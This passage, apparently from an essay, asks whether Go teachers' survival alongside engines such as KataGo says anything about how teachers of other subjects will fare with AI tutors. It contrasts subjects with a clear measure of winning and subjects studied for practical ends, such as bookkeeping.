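The main weakness of the comparison is that engines don't explain their moves in words. KataGo became popular with learners partly because it estimates the score in points, as humans do, while earlier engines gave only the chance of winning. According to Morse, this made it much more useful for study. A superintelligent tutor could also tell a student that the corner looked safe but wasn't, ask what they had expected White to do, and notice that they had made the same mistake last week. Chess sites already turn engine analysis into simple written comments. If Go teachers have survived mainly by explaining engines' moves, their survival is weak evidence that teachers of other subjects will survive AI that can do the explaining too.

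The Go school's students needed more than better explanations, though. Their engines could already find every mistake they made, but the students also needed a reason to play their own moves and make those mistakes, which a tutor that explained more wouldn't have given them.

Go is also unusually simple in that everyone agrees on what counts as winning. KataGo doesn't advise students on how to live or recommend a company's products, so players have little reason to suspect that its recommendations serve another purpose. An AI tutor in history or ethics would have to make judgements that no final score could check, so a second opinion from a human, even a less able one, would be more useful in those subjects.

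Perhaps the largest difference between Go and many other subjects is why people learn them. A Go player wants to beat a friend at the club or understand a beautiful game, and can still do either even though KataGo is stronger. Much other learning is practical, and someone who studies bookkeeping to get a job has little reason to continue once an AI keeps the books. The experience of Go teachers may therefore be a fair guide to the future for teachers of music, philosophy or chess, but bookkeeping teachers could lose all their students even if AI never teaches the subject.
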